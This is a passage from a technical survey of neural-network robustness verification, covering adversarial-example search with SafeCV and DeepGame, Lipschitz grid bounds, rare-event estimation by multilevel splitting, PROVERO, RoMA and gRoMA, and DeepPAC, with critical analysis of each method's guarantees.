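Suppose a grey image has four pixels, with brightness a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 in the top row and c = 0.4 and d = 0.1 in the bottom row. A toy network computes 2a + b + c + d and labels the image "light" if the total is at least 2.9, and "dark" otherwise. The original total is 1.2, so the label is "dark". The two rows are the features, and each move turns one pixel white (a value of 1). Distance is the number of changed pixels, so an adversarial example with two changes has a reward of 1/2 and one with three changes has a reward of 1/3.

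Suppose the search has already played one random game starting in each of the two rows. The game that started in the top row needed two changes, and the other needed three. The next round has four steps.

1. **Selection.** The search scores each row by its average reward plus a bonus, √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of games played so far and n is the number that began in that row. Both bonuses are √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18. The top row scores 1.68 and the bottom row 1.51, so the search selects the top row.
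2. **Expansion.** It adds the two moves available there, whitening a and whitening b, to its tree.
3. **Simulation.** It plays a random game from each new move. Whitening a brings the total to 2.8, which is still dark. A random move then whitens c, and the total of 3.4 is light, so this game earns 1/2. Whitening b brings the total only to 1.9. Random moves whiten d and then c before the label changes, so this game earns 1/3.
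4. **Back-propagation.** It adds both rewards to every position on the way back to the start. The top row now has three games and an average reward of 0.44.

In the following round, the bonus is 0.96 for the top row and 1.67 for the bottom row, which has had only one game. The bottom row scores higher, 2.00 against 1.41, so the search chooses it. The bonus keeps the search from always choosing a row that succeeded early.

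The best result so far is two changes. This is the minimum, but the search has not yet proved it because it has tried only three of the four possible single-pixel changes. Checking the fourth would complete the proof in this example, but on a real image the number of untried changes is enormous.

### SafeCV's results

Wicker and colleagues used SafeCV to test convolutional networks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of one minute per image. Its adversarial examples changed an average of 14.1 values on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimises L0 distance changed only 8.5 on MNIST, but it uses the network's gradients, which SafeCV does not. On CIFAR-10 that attack changed 5.8 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attack could have changed anywhere from 5.8 to 17.4 values, and it is unclear which method changed fewer.

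SafeCV was much faster on a network with three convolutional layers that had won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. It took about 0.3 seconds per image, and changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values was enough to alter the label. Wicker and colleagues then took the 500 images that the network had not classified as green and searched for changes that would make it do so. They succeeded on every image, changing 3.23 values on average. Four examples for VGG16 needed between 113 and 287 changes.

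They also printed an altered picture of a traffic light and photographed it from several angles and distances. YOLO, an object-recognition network, still misclassified it. The search found all these failures. When it finds none, showing that the image is safe requires a further argument.

### From grid points to a continuous region

That argument can use a Lipschitz constant and a grid over the neighbourhood of x, with spacing τ in each of the n pixel values. If k is again the Lipschitz bound on the margin, a grid point with margin m has a safe ball of radius m/k around it. Checking the grid points is enough to verify the whole region if these balls cover the gaps between them.

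Let h be the greatest distance from any input to its nearest grid point. The condition is then

margin at g ≥ k·h, for every grid point g.

The value of h depends on the distance metric, because the input farthest from the grid points lies at the center of a grid cell and differs from the nearest grid point by τ/2 in every pixel.

| Distance | h for n pixel values | h for an MNIST image (n = 784) |
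|---|---|---|
| L∞ | τ/2 | 0.5τ |
| L2 | √n·τ/2 | 14τ |
| L1 | n·τ/2 | 392τ |

Suppose the L∞ radius is 0.1, k is 20 and the smallest margin at any grid point is 0.5. The condition requires 20·τ/2 ≤ 0.5, so the spacing can be at most 0.05. Each pixel then takes five values: the original, two above it and two below. Four pixels give 5^4 = 625 grid points, and sixteen give about 153 billion. An MNIST image gives 5^784, a number with 548 digits. With L2 distance and the same k and margin, the spacing would have to be 28 times finer.

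The first version of this argument, in Wicker and colleagues' paper, used L1 distance but took h to be τ/2, which is correct only for a single pixel. It also relied on the smallest change in confidence between any two inputs with different labels. If a network's confidence varies continuously, this change can be arbitrarily close to zero, because two such inputs can lie just either side of a boundary. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) corrects h and uses the margin at each grid point instead. It sets k to the largest sum of the Lipschitz constants of two classes' confidences.

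Their theorem states that if every grid point in the region meets the condition and the nearest adversarial grid point is at distance d, the true radius lies between d − h and d. But the condition is almost never true when the grid contains an adversarial example, because the label then changes between neighbouring grid points. If two neighbouring points have different labels and both meet the condition, the difference between the two classes' confidences must change by at least 2kh over a distance of τ. However, k limits that change to kτ, and 2h is larger than τ for L1 or L2 distance with more than one pixel. For L∞ the two can only just be equal.

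If every grid point within ρ + h of x has the same label as x and meets the condition, the network is locally robust at radius ρ. Making the grid finer can bring ρ arbitrarily close to the true radius, so the lower bound converges in principle. However, no single spacing guarantees an error of at most h.

This argument does not apply to L0 distance. A pixel value between two grid values counts as one full changed pixel, however close it is to either of them, so a finer grid does not reduce h. Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, therefore limits the guarantee to the other three distances.

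### DeepGame's two problems

Wu and colleagues built their method into a tool called DeepGame, which bounds the robustness radius from above and below. This is useful because, as *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out, most sound verifiers can compute only a lower bound.

DeepGame's first problem is to find the maximum safe radius, another name for the robustness radius. If the search region contains no adversarial example, the answer is only that the radius is larger than the region. Both players try to reach an adversarial example as close to x as possible, as in SafeCV.

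The second problem, feature robustness, is to find how far an image can change when changes are restricted to its most robust part. DeepGame divides the pixels into non-overlapping features. In the simple version, for each feature, it finds the distance to the nearest adversarial example that changes only that feature, then takes the largest distance. In the full version, the first player can choose a new feature after every move. Here the players are opponents, and the first tries to maximize the distance while the second tries to minimize it.

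Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat outdoors. Changing two suitable pixels can alter the label, so the maximum safe radius is two pixels in L0 distance. Changes confined to the sky or the cat need three pixels, those confined to the trees need four, and those confined to the grass need five. The feature robustness is therefore five. With a budget of four pixels, an adversarial example exists, but not if all the changes have to be in the grass. Feature robustness can never be smaller than the maximum safe radius, because confining the changes cannot reduce the distance needed to alter the label.

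| Problem | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum safe radius | Monte Carlo tree search | Admissible A* |
| Feature robustness | Monte Carlo tree search | Alpha–beta pruning |

Admissible A* keeps a list of altered images and expands the one with the lowest score first. The score is the image's distance from the original plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the nearest change of label. This estimate is the margin m divided by the Lipschitz bound k, and it never exceeds the true remaining distance. The lower bound rises each time the algorithm has checked every combination of changes up to a given number of steps. This check alone rules out label changes only at grid points, so a bound for the continuous region still needs the Lipschitz condition.

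Alpha–beta pruning saves work by dropping features that cannot be the most robust. If the search has already established that the grass needs five changes and then finds an adversarial example with three changes in the sky, it can stop examining the sky, because the sky is less robust than the grass whatever other examples it contains.

Both bounds are "anytime", meaning that a user can stop the computation at any point and still have an answer. The upper bound is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, so it can only fall, while the lower bound can only rise. If the search runs to the end, they meet at the distance to the closest adversarial example on the grid. A full search takes time polynomial in the ratio of the region's radius to the grid spacing, but exponential in the number of pixel values.

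### Bounds and running times

Wu and colleagues tested networks with four convolutional layers. The MNIST network classified 99.36% of test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 78.30%. For one image of a 4, the L2 bounds on the maximum safe radius were 0.012 and 2.84. The lower bound allows about three brightness levels of change in a single pixel. The upper bound is equivalent to turning eight pixels from black to white. The true radius could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 200.

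Each round of tree search typically took minutes. A* rounds also took minutes at first but could take hours as the tree grew. For a fixed number of rounds, the gap between the bounds widened as Wu and colleagues let the search change more of the image, from two features to all ten. The bounds, which they call convergent, do move towards each other but remained far apart on a full image. The figure of 0.012 is hard to check because the paper does not report the Lipschitz constant or the grid spacing behind it.

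The gap between the bounds was smaller for feature robustness on a CIFAR-10 image of a ship. The upper bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then to 1.75 over three rounds, and the lower bound was 0.48. In three of the ten features, changing a single value was enough to cause a misclassification. For a speed-limit sign from GTSRB, the tree search found no adversarial example in at least one feature, and Wu and colleagues conclude that this feature is robust. That conclusion is valid only if the search covered every change to the feature on a sufficiently fine grid.

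DeepGame did better as an attack. Wu and colleagues compared tools on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. They allowed ten minutes per image and counted the changed pixels. DeepTRE, in the table, is a related tool that examines many pixel combinations in parallel.

| Tool | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
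| Carlini–Wagner (L0) | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| DeepTRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |

For this comparison, DeepGame used a version of A* that deliberately overestimates the remaining distance to find failures sooner. Because of this and its use of L0 distance, its figures are only upper bounds. An upper bound from a search depends heavily on how the search is set up. For example, SafeCV's 27.96 on MNIST is about twice the 14.1 that Wicker and colleagues reported for a different network with different settings.

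### Loose Lipschitz constants

Any valid k gives a true lower bound, but a k that is larger than necessary gives a smaller bound. A common way to get a valid k is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. This product can be too large because there may be no single change that every layer stretches by its largest factor.

*LEVIS* (2024) compared radii from a product of this kind with radii from an exact solver, on a network that predicts power flows in an electricity grid. The solver's radius was 16.24 and the product's was 4.52 in the L∞ norm, 28.12 and 12.88 in L2, and 47.28 and 4.80 in L1. A valid bound can therefore be too small by a factor of almost ten, though these ratios may not carry over to image classifiers because the network is not convolutional.

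A loose constant also adds work to a grid search. In the earlier example, doubling k from 20 to 40 halves the spacing, so each pixel takes nine values instead of five and the four-pixel grid grows from 625 points to 6,561. Wu and colleagues' 2018 paper incorrectly states that the number of grid points is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant. Wu's thesis changes this to "proportional", which is roughly right for one pixel, but for n pixels the number grows roughly as the nth power of the constant.

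### What the search learns

Tree search learns which changes to one image have led to nearby failures. It stores a reward and a visit count for each position and uses them to decide what to try next. It doesn't change the network, and it starts from scratch for each new image. The stored averages don't bound the margin at images the search has not visited, so tree search alone gives only an upper bound on the radius. It can find an adversarial example, but it can't rule out a closer one until it has covered every possibility.

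Wu's thesis describes a later version of the game for video, in which the first player picks a pattern of motion between frames and the second alters it. This version uses a gradient-based search instead of tree search to get the upper bound, and still uses A* for the lower bound.

The same search method can help prove a property if it explores sets of inputs instead of individual images. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose the order in which an exact verifier handles its sub-problems. Each sub-problem fixes some ReLU units as active or inactive and so covers a set of inputs. The search favours sub-problems that the verifier has already split many times and those with the most negative lower bounds, which seem most likely to contain a counterexample. If there is no counterexample, the verifier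 eventually proves every sub-problem, and the property holds.

On 552 problems, this was up to 15.2 times faster on MNIST and up to 24.7 times faster on CIFAR-10 than the verifiers used for comparison. The order matters most when a counterexample exists, since a proof has to deal with every sub-problem. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) adds that the method follows a fixed policy and can perform worse when its estimates of where to look are wrong.

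### Distance bounds and failure probability

DeepGame's upper and lower bounds are distances, and neither has an error chance δ. The upper bound of 2.84 for the image of a 4 is certain, even though the search that found it made random moves. A lower bound with a valid Lipschitz constant and a fine enough grid applies to every input within that distance. At convergence the result is deterministic, apart from the error due to the grid.

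We cannot infer the failure probability p from the adversarial example at 2.84 alone. The example might be one of very few in its neighbourhood, in which case p is tiny, or it might lie at the edge of a large misclassified area, in which case p is larger.

The number of failed attempts in a tree search also does not give a bound on p, because the plain sampling bound requires independent draws from the stated distribution. Tree search chooses each image based on earlier results and returns repeatedly to the same parts of the picture. Estimating p therefore requires a sampling scheme with known probabilities.

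## Estimating very small failure probabilities with multilevel splitting and RoMA

Independent draws from the stated distribution are the simplest scheme of this kind, and the share of draws that fail is an estimate of p. When p is small, though, most samples contain no failures at all. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, judge an estimate by its relative error, which is its standard deviation divided by p. For n draws this is

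√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

A relative error of 10% therefore takes n = 100/p draws. A sample of that size contains about 100 failures, and this count typically varies by about 10 between samples. The required number of draws is 100,000 if p is 10^-3 and 10^12 if p is 10^-10. The plain sampling bound needs far fewer draws because it only shows that p is below a limit.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

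Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, replaced the rare event with a series of common ones. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, goes back to a 1951 paper on how particles pass through matter. The method relies on the margin, which falls to zero when the label changes.

Take a falling series of thresholds m₁ > m₂ > … > m_K = 0. An input with a margin of zero or less is also below every earlier threshold, so

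p = Pr(margin ≤ m₁) × Pr(margin ≤ m₂ given margin ≤ m₁) × … × Pr(margin ≤ 0 given margin ≤ m_(K−1)).

If the thresholds are close enough together, each factor is around 0.1, which is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The algorithm chooses the thresholds as it runs.

1. Draw N inputs from the stated distribution and compute their margins.
2. Sort them by margin and set the threshold so that the lowest tenth fall at or below it. If a tenth or more have already failed, set it to zero.
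3. Record the share of inputs at or below the threshold. If the threshold is zero, stop and multiply all the recorded shares.
4. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
5. Move each copy by M Metropolis–Hastings steps, then return to step 2.

Without step 5, the sample would consist of many duplicates of a few inputs. A Metropolis–Hastings step proposes a small random move for a copy. If the distribution is uniform and each move is as likely as its reverse, the algorithm accepts the move when the new input is still in the neighbourhood and its margin is still at or below the threshold. Otherwise the copy stays where it is. After enough steps, the copies spread out over all the inputs at or below the threshold, as if drawn independently. Webb and colleagues adjust the size of the moves for each copy, halving it if fewer than 23.4% of proposals are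 accepted and raising it by 2% if more are.

Suppose the input is a single number z between 0 and 1, the margin grows with z, and the network fails when z is at most 0.001. The lowest tenth of the first sample lies below about 0.1. The copies then spread out between 0 and 0.1, and the lowest tenth of those lies below about 0.01. The third level reaches 0.001, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

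### What a million forward passes buy

Ten levels that each keep a tenth of the inputs give an estimate of 10^-10. With 1,000 inputs and 100 steps per level, each level takes 100,000 forward passes through the network, or about a million in total. Plain sampling would need 10^12 passes to estimate the same probability with a 10% error. A failure a thousand times rarer would add only three levels.

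However, a million passes give a relative error of at least about 30%, not 10%. Even if the moves produced independent inputs, each factor would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Over ten levels these add up to 0.09, and the relative error is the square root of that. Reducing it to 10% takes 9,000 inputs and about nine million passes, still about 100,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

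If the network never fails in the neighbourhood, the threshold never reaches zero and the basic algorithm runs forever. Webb and colleagues therefore set a floor and return zero once the running product falls below it. In one experiment the floor was e^−250, or about 10^−109.

### How the estimates compared with plain sampling

The most demanding test used a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of its 500 properties could fail and 328 could not. Webb and colleagues ran splitting with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per level, and plain sampling with 10^10 draws. Both methods estimated a failure probability of zero for all 328 safe properties. Splitting found failures for all 172 of the other properties, but plain sampling returned zero for eight of them.

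They then estimated how often small changes alter the label of an image. The times below are per estimate.

| Task | Network | Splitting | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car collisions | small, six inputs | about 3 seconds | about 3 minutes for 10^10 draws |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | fully connected, two hidden layers of 256 units | a few minutes | about 20 minutes for 5 × 10^9 draws |
| CIFAR-100 | convolutional, about 2 million weights | 5 to 15 minutes | about an hour for 5 × 10^6 draws |

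Multilevel splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. Larger inputs needed more steps. On MNIST, 250 steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, but CIFAR-10, with about four times as many input values, needed more.

Webb and colleagues also followed a convolutional MNIST network during training to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.1. For 50 test images, they estimated p at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Training reduced the typical p at 0.2, but at 0.3 p began to rise again after about 20 rounds. A yes-or-no verifier would not have shown this change if the images had counterexamples throughout. The certification method used in the training ran out of memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, so it could not check them.

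### Failure regions that the search never reaches

An estimate above zero proves that failures exist, because the algorithm has found at least one, but the size of the estimate can be wrong. An estimate of zero does not prove that there are none. In theory, splitting is unbiased if the inputs at each level are perfect draws from below the threshold, but a limited number of steps leaves the copies too close to where they started. Webb and colleagues saw larger biases when they kept a quarter or half of the inputs at each level instead of a tenth.

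The most serious error occurs when every copy misses a failure region. Suppose a neighbourhood contains two failure regions, one with probability 10^-10 at the bottom of a broad slope of falling margins, and a larger one with probability 10^-6 surrounded by inputs with high margins. An initial sample of 1,000 misses the larger region in 99.9% of runs. The surviving copies then follow the slope to the smaller region. Small moves are unlikely to take them across the high-margin area to the larger one, because the algorithm rejects any move that ends in that area. The estimate comes out near 10^-10, 10,000 times too low.

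Repeated runs would probably give the same wrong answer, so the very small spread that Webb and colleagues found across 30 runs doesn't rule this error out. Their comparisons with plain sampling are better evidence, but on the collision network those comparisons covered only failure probabilities above about 3 × 10^-7. For rarer failures, the exact verifiers confirmed that failures existed but didn't measure how common they were.

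Bai and colleagues deal with the same problem in importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and weights each failure to correct for the change. If the new distribution is centred on one of two failure regions, a rare draw from the other can get an enormous weight and badly distort the estimate. They therefore find the most probable failure with an exact optimiser, exclude the half-space beyond it, and search again until no failures remain. This accounts for every region when the inputs follow a normal distribution and the network is piecewise linear. But each search is a mixed-integer program over the whole network, so the method requires much of the computation that sampling was meant to avoid.

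Splitting also gives no error probability δ, so its estimate can't support a statement that p ≤ η the way the plain sampling bound can. Zhao lists two faster successors to splitting, a 2021 variant and a 2023 method that uses the network's gradients to choose its moves. At the time of his 2025 survey, no benchmark existed for comparing such estimators.

### Testing whether p is below a threshold

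An engineer who only needs to know whether p is acceptable does not need to estimate it. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, a tool that checks this using independent draws. The user sets the allowed failure probability η, a tolerance t and the maximum error probability δ. PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if p ≤ η, and "no" with probability at least 1 − δ if p > η + t. If p lies in between, it may return either answer.

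PROVERO starts with questions that take few draws. To decide whether p is below 0.1, for instance, it might first test whether p is below 0.15 or above 0.25. If p is really 0.3, this settles the matter. If the result is unclear, the tool moves the outer limit closer to η, halving the interval, and draws a new sample. Telling p ≤ a from p > b takes

n = (√(3a) + √(2b))² / (b − a)² × ln(1/δ′)

draws, where δ′ is δ divided by the largest number of tests that the run may need. This division keeps the total chance of a wrong answer below δ. With η = 0.1, t = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true p of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 draws. Estimating p to within half the tolerance would take over 55 million by the formula that Baluta and colleagues use for comparison.

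They ran the tool on five large convolutional networks for ImageNet photographs, including VGG16, with δ = 0.01 and L2 radii from 2/255 to 14/255. It gave a yes-or-no answer within 2,000 seconds in more than 98% of cases. ERAN, an incomplete verifier, timed out on all five networks.

Every "yes" in these experiments shows only that p ≤ η + t, not that p ≤ η. PROVERO tests an interval below η only if the interval is wider than the tolerance t, and η was never larger than t, so every "yes" came from the final test, which has this weaker guarantee. On ImageNet, η + t was 0.002 or 0.02, depending on the setting. On MNIST, the strictest setting had η = 0.0001 but t = 0.001, so a "yes" there means that p is at most 0.0011.

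The early tests also saved little on robust images. In that strictest setting, the median number of draws was 83,121, which is what the formula gives for a run that reaches the final test without an early answer. The plain sampling bound needs only about 4,200 draws with no failures to show p ≤ 0.0011. A single failure among them would rule out that conclusion, whereas PROVERO can still return "yes" after a few failures. The number of draws remains roughly proportional to 1/η when t shrinks along with η, so a threshold of one in a billion would take more than 10^11 draws.

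The radii on ImageNet were very small for random changes. VGG16 takes 150,528 pixel values as input, so if pixels run from 0 to 1, a random change with an L2 size of 14/255 alters a typical value by less than a twentieth of one brightness level. It isn't surprising that a network usually keeps its label under such changes. An attacker, however, could concentrate a change of the same L2 size on a few pixels.

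Baluta and colleagues found that PROVERO's results help rank images by how hard they are to attack. For each image, they looked for the largest radius at which PROVERO returned "yes" with η = 0.001. The correlation between this radius and the smallest change that an attack needed to succeed averaged 0.86 for one gradient-based attack and 0.84 for Carlini–Wagner.

### RoMA reads the failure rate from a fitted curve

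*RoMA* (Robustness Measurement and Assessment; Levy and Katz, 2021) is meant for much rarer failures. Aviation authorities expect the most serious failures to occur at most once in 10^9 operating hours, and counting failures at that rate is impractical. RoMA instead fits a curve to the scores of a small sample and extends it to the point of failure.

1. Draw perturbed copies of the image, 1,000 in the main experiments.
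2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any label other than the original one. Confidences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails.
4. If they do not, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score h with (h^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln h if λ = 0. Software picks the λ that makes the scores look most normal. If they fail the test again, return no result.
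5. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. The estimated failure probability is 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ), where c is the confidence that counts as a failure, transformed in the same way as the scores, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Levy and Katz set c to 0.6. They argue that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low, so they count only confident errors. This makes their failure probability smaller than p as defined here, sometimes by a lot. In their first worked example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The 0.6 threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and they report that the image is 95.91% robust. But the network predicts any label that has more than half of the total confidence, and the fitted curve puts about 49% of copies above 0.5, so roughly half the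 copies get the wrong label.

The RoMA experiment used a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ radius of 0.04. Only 1,282 of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. After the transformation, RoMA returned a result for 90.48% of the test images, and the whole run took 37 minutes. The average failure rate ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats. Rates this high could be measured directly by counting failures among the same perturbed copies, without fitting a curve. The experiment therefore doesn't test RoMA on the rare failures it was designed for.

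### Does a curve that fits the bulk hold in the tail?

RoMA's guarantee depends on the scores following a normal distribution far beyond the largest score in the sample. Among 1,000 normally distributed scores, only about one lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. A failure probability of 10^-9 corresponds to six standard deviations, where the sample almost certainly contains no scores. The Anderson–Darling test gives extra weight to the tails, but it uses only the sampled scores, so it can't check whether the distribution is still normal that far out.

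Suppose the scores of 99.99% of copies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The other 0.01% fall in a small region where the network gives a wrong label with 90% confidence, so the true failure probability is about 10^-4. A sample of 1,000 copies misses this region in about 90% of runs. In those runs the scores are a sample from a normal distribution, so the normality test usually accepts the fit. The threshold of 0.6 lies six standard deviations above the mean, and RoMA reports a failure probability of about 10^-9, which is 100,000 times too low.

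Such a region is plausible because networks can misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. The normal curve is also an approximation at best, since confidences can't exceed 1 and a normal distribution has no upper limit. Failing to reject a normal distribution is not evidence that the scores follow one beyond the sample, although Levy and Katz write that the test "guarantees the soundness" of the result.

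Even when the scores are normally distributed, small errors in the fit change the estimated failure probability by a larger factor further into the tail. With 1,000 scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 2%. At six standard deviations from the mean, this error changes the estimated failure probability by a factor of about two in either direction. RoMA reports no interval or error chance δ for this uncertainty.

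### gRoMA averages over a category

A regulator would want a figure for a whole category, such as all pictures of pedestrians. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, run RoMA on a sample of images from one category, leave out those that the network misclassifies to begin with, and average the rest. They then use Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far this average may be from the true one. For n independent scores that always lie between a and b, the chance of an error larger than e is at most

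2 exp(−2ne²/(b − a)²).

The evaluation used 100 images from each CIFAR-10 category and allowed an error of five percentage points. The convolutional network scored between 99.52% and 99.91%, and the reported chance that the error exceeded this limit was at most 0.16% in every category.

That last figure depends on an invalid step. Levy and colleagues set the range of the robustness scores to five standard deviations either side of the mean, calculated from the scores themselves. Hoeffding's inequality needs limits that every possible score falls within, and a sample of 100 can't establish them because it may miss a few very fragile images. Robustness scores can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and with that range the formula gives an upper limit of 2 exp(−0.5), or about 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the chance of error to 1% with the full range would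 take about 1,060 images.

An error of five percentage points is also large compared with the scores, since a category with a measured failure rate of 0.09% could have a true rate of just over 5%. The inequality also covers only the error from the choice of images. It treats each RoMA score as exact, so it doesn't include errors in the fitted tail.

The sample must also represent the category. For the airplane category, the team used only pictures of the Airbus A320-200. This category got the highest score, as the team had expected for a single type of aircraft, but the result doesn't apply to airplanes in general.

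### The comparison with exact counting

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite a comparison with exact failure rates as their main evidence that RoMA is accurate. They report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact rates on small networks, such as the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks, in less than 16 minutes.

The exact rates come from the Exact Count algorithm, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*. It uses an exact verifier to check whether a region contains any failing inputs and whether it contains any passing ones. If it contains both, the algorithm splits the region in half and repeats the checks on each part, until every part either fails completely or passes completely. Adding up the failing parts gives the rate. Marzari and colleagues proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions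 of a 3-SAT formula.

The original results, in Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), *Towards Robust LLMs*, differ from the 2026 description. Exact Count finished on six small synthetic networks but timed out after 24 hours on a seventh and on all five ACAS Xu networks. RoMA returned scores for the ACAS Xu networks in under 16 minutes, but its scores could be compared with exact rates only on the six synthetic networks.

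| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Exact Count: seconds | RoMA: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | 2,636 | 467 |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | 794 | 487 |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | 3,696 | 486 |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | 374 | 458 |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | 211 | 466 |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | 3,561 | 444 |

RoMA's estimates are within one percentage point of Exact Count's, and Exact Count was faster on two networks. But all six failure rates are above 10%, and counting the failures in 10,000 random draws would estimate each of them with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The comparison is evidence that RoMA works when failures are common and random sampling is enough, but it includes no case in which failures are rare.

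### A proposal for regulatory certificates

Levy and Perl want regulators to use RoMA and gRoMA to certify high-risk AI systems. They point out that laws such as the EU AI Act require these systems to be robust but don't specify a numerical limit or a way to measure robustness. Under their proposal, a public authority sets the allowed failure probability η and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then computes an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is at most η. An outside body could repeat the test without seeing the network's weights.

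Separating the two decisions is sensible because engineers cannot determine by measurement how much risk is acceptable. It also gives the developer a published limit that a later test can disprove. This part of the proposal would work equally well with another statistical method.

Their case study is an automatic emergency braking system with a limit of 10^-9 failures per operating hour. They divide this risk among glare, lens scratches and electronic noise, and weight each by how often a car would encounter it. They describe the procedure but report no measurements, and leave testing on a real system to future work.

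Such a test would need too many images to be practical. The suggested way to choose the sample size is Hoeffding's inequality. For scores between 0 and 1, a limit of 10^-9 and 99% confidence, it requires ln(100)/(2 × 10^-18), or about 2.3 × 10^18 images, even if RoMA finds no risk in any of them. At the speed of the CIFAR-10 experiment, this would take about 16 billion years. The plain sampling bound needs far fewer clean draws, 4.6 billion, and makes no assumption about the shape of the tail.

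The limit also applies to an hour of driving, while RoMA's result applies to one perturbed image. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 108,000 in an hour, so if every wrong frame counted as a failure, the limit per frame would be about 10^-14. But a braking system might tolerate single errors by combining several frames or using radar as well. Zhao notes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that turning a network's failure probability into a claim about the system requires a model of its other parts. Levy and Perl don't provide such a model for the braking system.

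They acknowledge that sampling may miss "a narrow but catastrophic vulnerability" and so certify an unsafe system. When the scores are not normally distributed, they suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until they are, and marking the rest as uncertified. This could leave out the most dangerous conditions, because the disturbances that produce normally distributed scores are not necessarily the ones a car will meet on the road.

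## Fitting a linear model around an input with DeepPAC

RoMA fits a curve to the scores of random copies of an image and extends it to the point of failure. DeepPAC also extrapolates from random copies, but it fits a function of the pixel values, so it can estimate where in the neighbourhood the network comes closest to failing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, designed it for networks whose weights are hidden, so it needs only the class scores. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "approximately" refers to the allowed failure probability η and "probably" to the error chance δ. The paper writes ε for η and η for δ.

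### The surrogate and its largest error

Let a be the label at x. For every other label b, the score difference is Δ_b(x′) = s_b(x′) − s_a(x′), and the network keeps its label as long as all of these differences are negative. DeepPAC approximates each one with an affine function, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of the m pixel values:

g_b(x′) = w₀ + w₁x′₁ + … + w_m x′_m.

1. Draw K inputs independently and uniformly from the L∞ neighbourhood of x and record the network's scores.
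2. Choose the weights that minimise λ, the largest gap between g_b and Δ_b over all the samples and labels.
3. Find the highest value of each g_b in the neighbourhood. This needs no search: raise every pixel with a positive weight by r and lower the others by r.
4. If the highest of these values plus λ is negative, answer "yes". Otherwise, run the network on the input from step 3, which may turn out to be a real adversarial example.

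Step 2 is a linear program even though the network isn't linear, because the network's scores have already been recorded and the only unknowns are the linear model's weights and λ.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two labels. From 2,182 samples they obtain the surrogate −22.405 + 2.800x₁ − 9.095x₂, with λ = 9.821. The surrogate is highest at (1, −1), where it equals −10.510. Adding λ gives −0.689, which is negative, so the answer is "yes".

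### Scenario optimisation

By construction, the surrogate is within λ of the network at every sampled input. Scenario optimisation, a technique from control engineering, bounds how often the difference between them will exceed λ at a new input. It solves problems with infinitely many constraints, here one for each possible input, by using a random sample of the constraints.

The argument uses the support set, which *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) defines as the samples whose removal would change the solution. A convex program with d unknowns has at most d such samples. If we draw one more input, making K + 1, and it breaks the fitted limit, then adding it to the program would change the solution, so it belongs to the support set of the enlarged sample. All K + 1 inputs came from the same distribution, so the chance that the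 last one is in the support set is at most d/(K + 1). Conformal prediction applies the same kind of argument to ranks.

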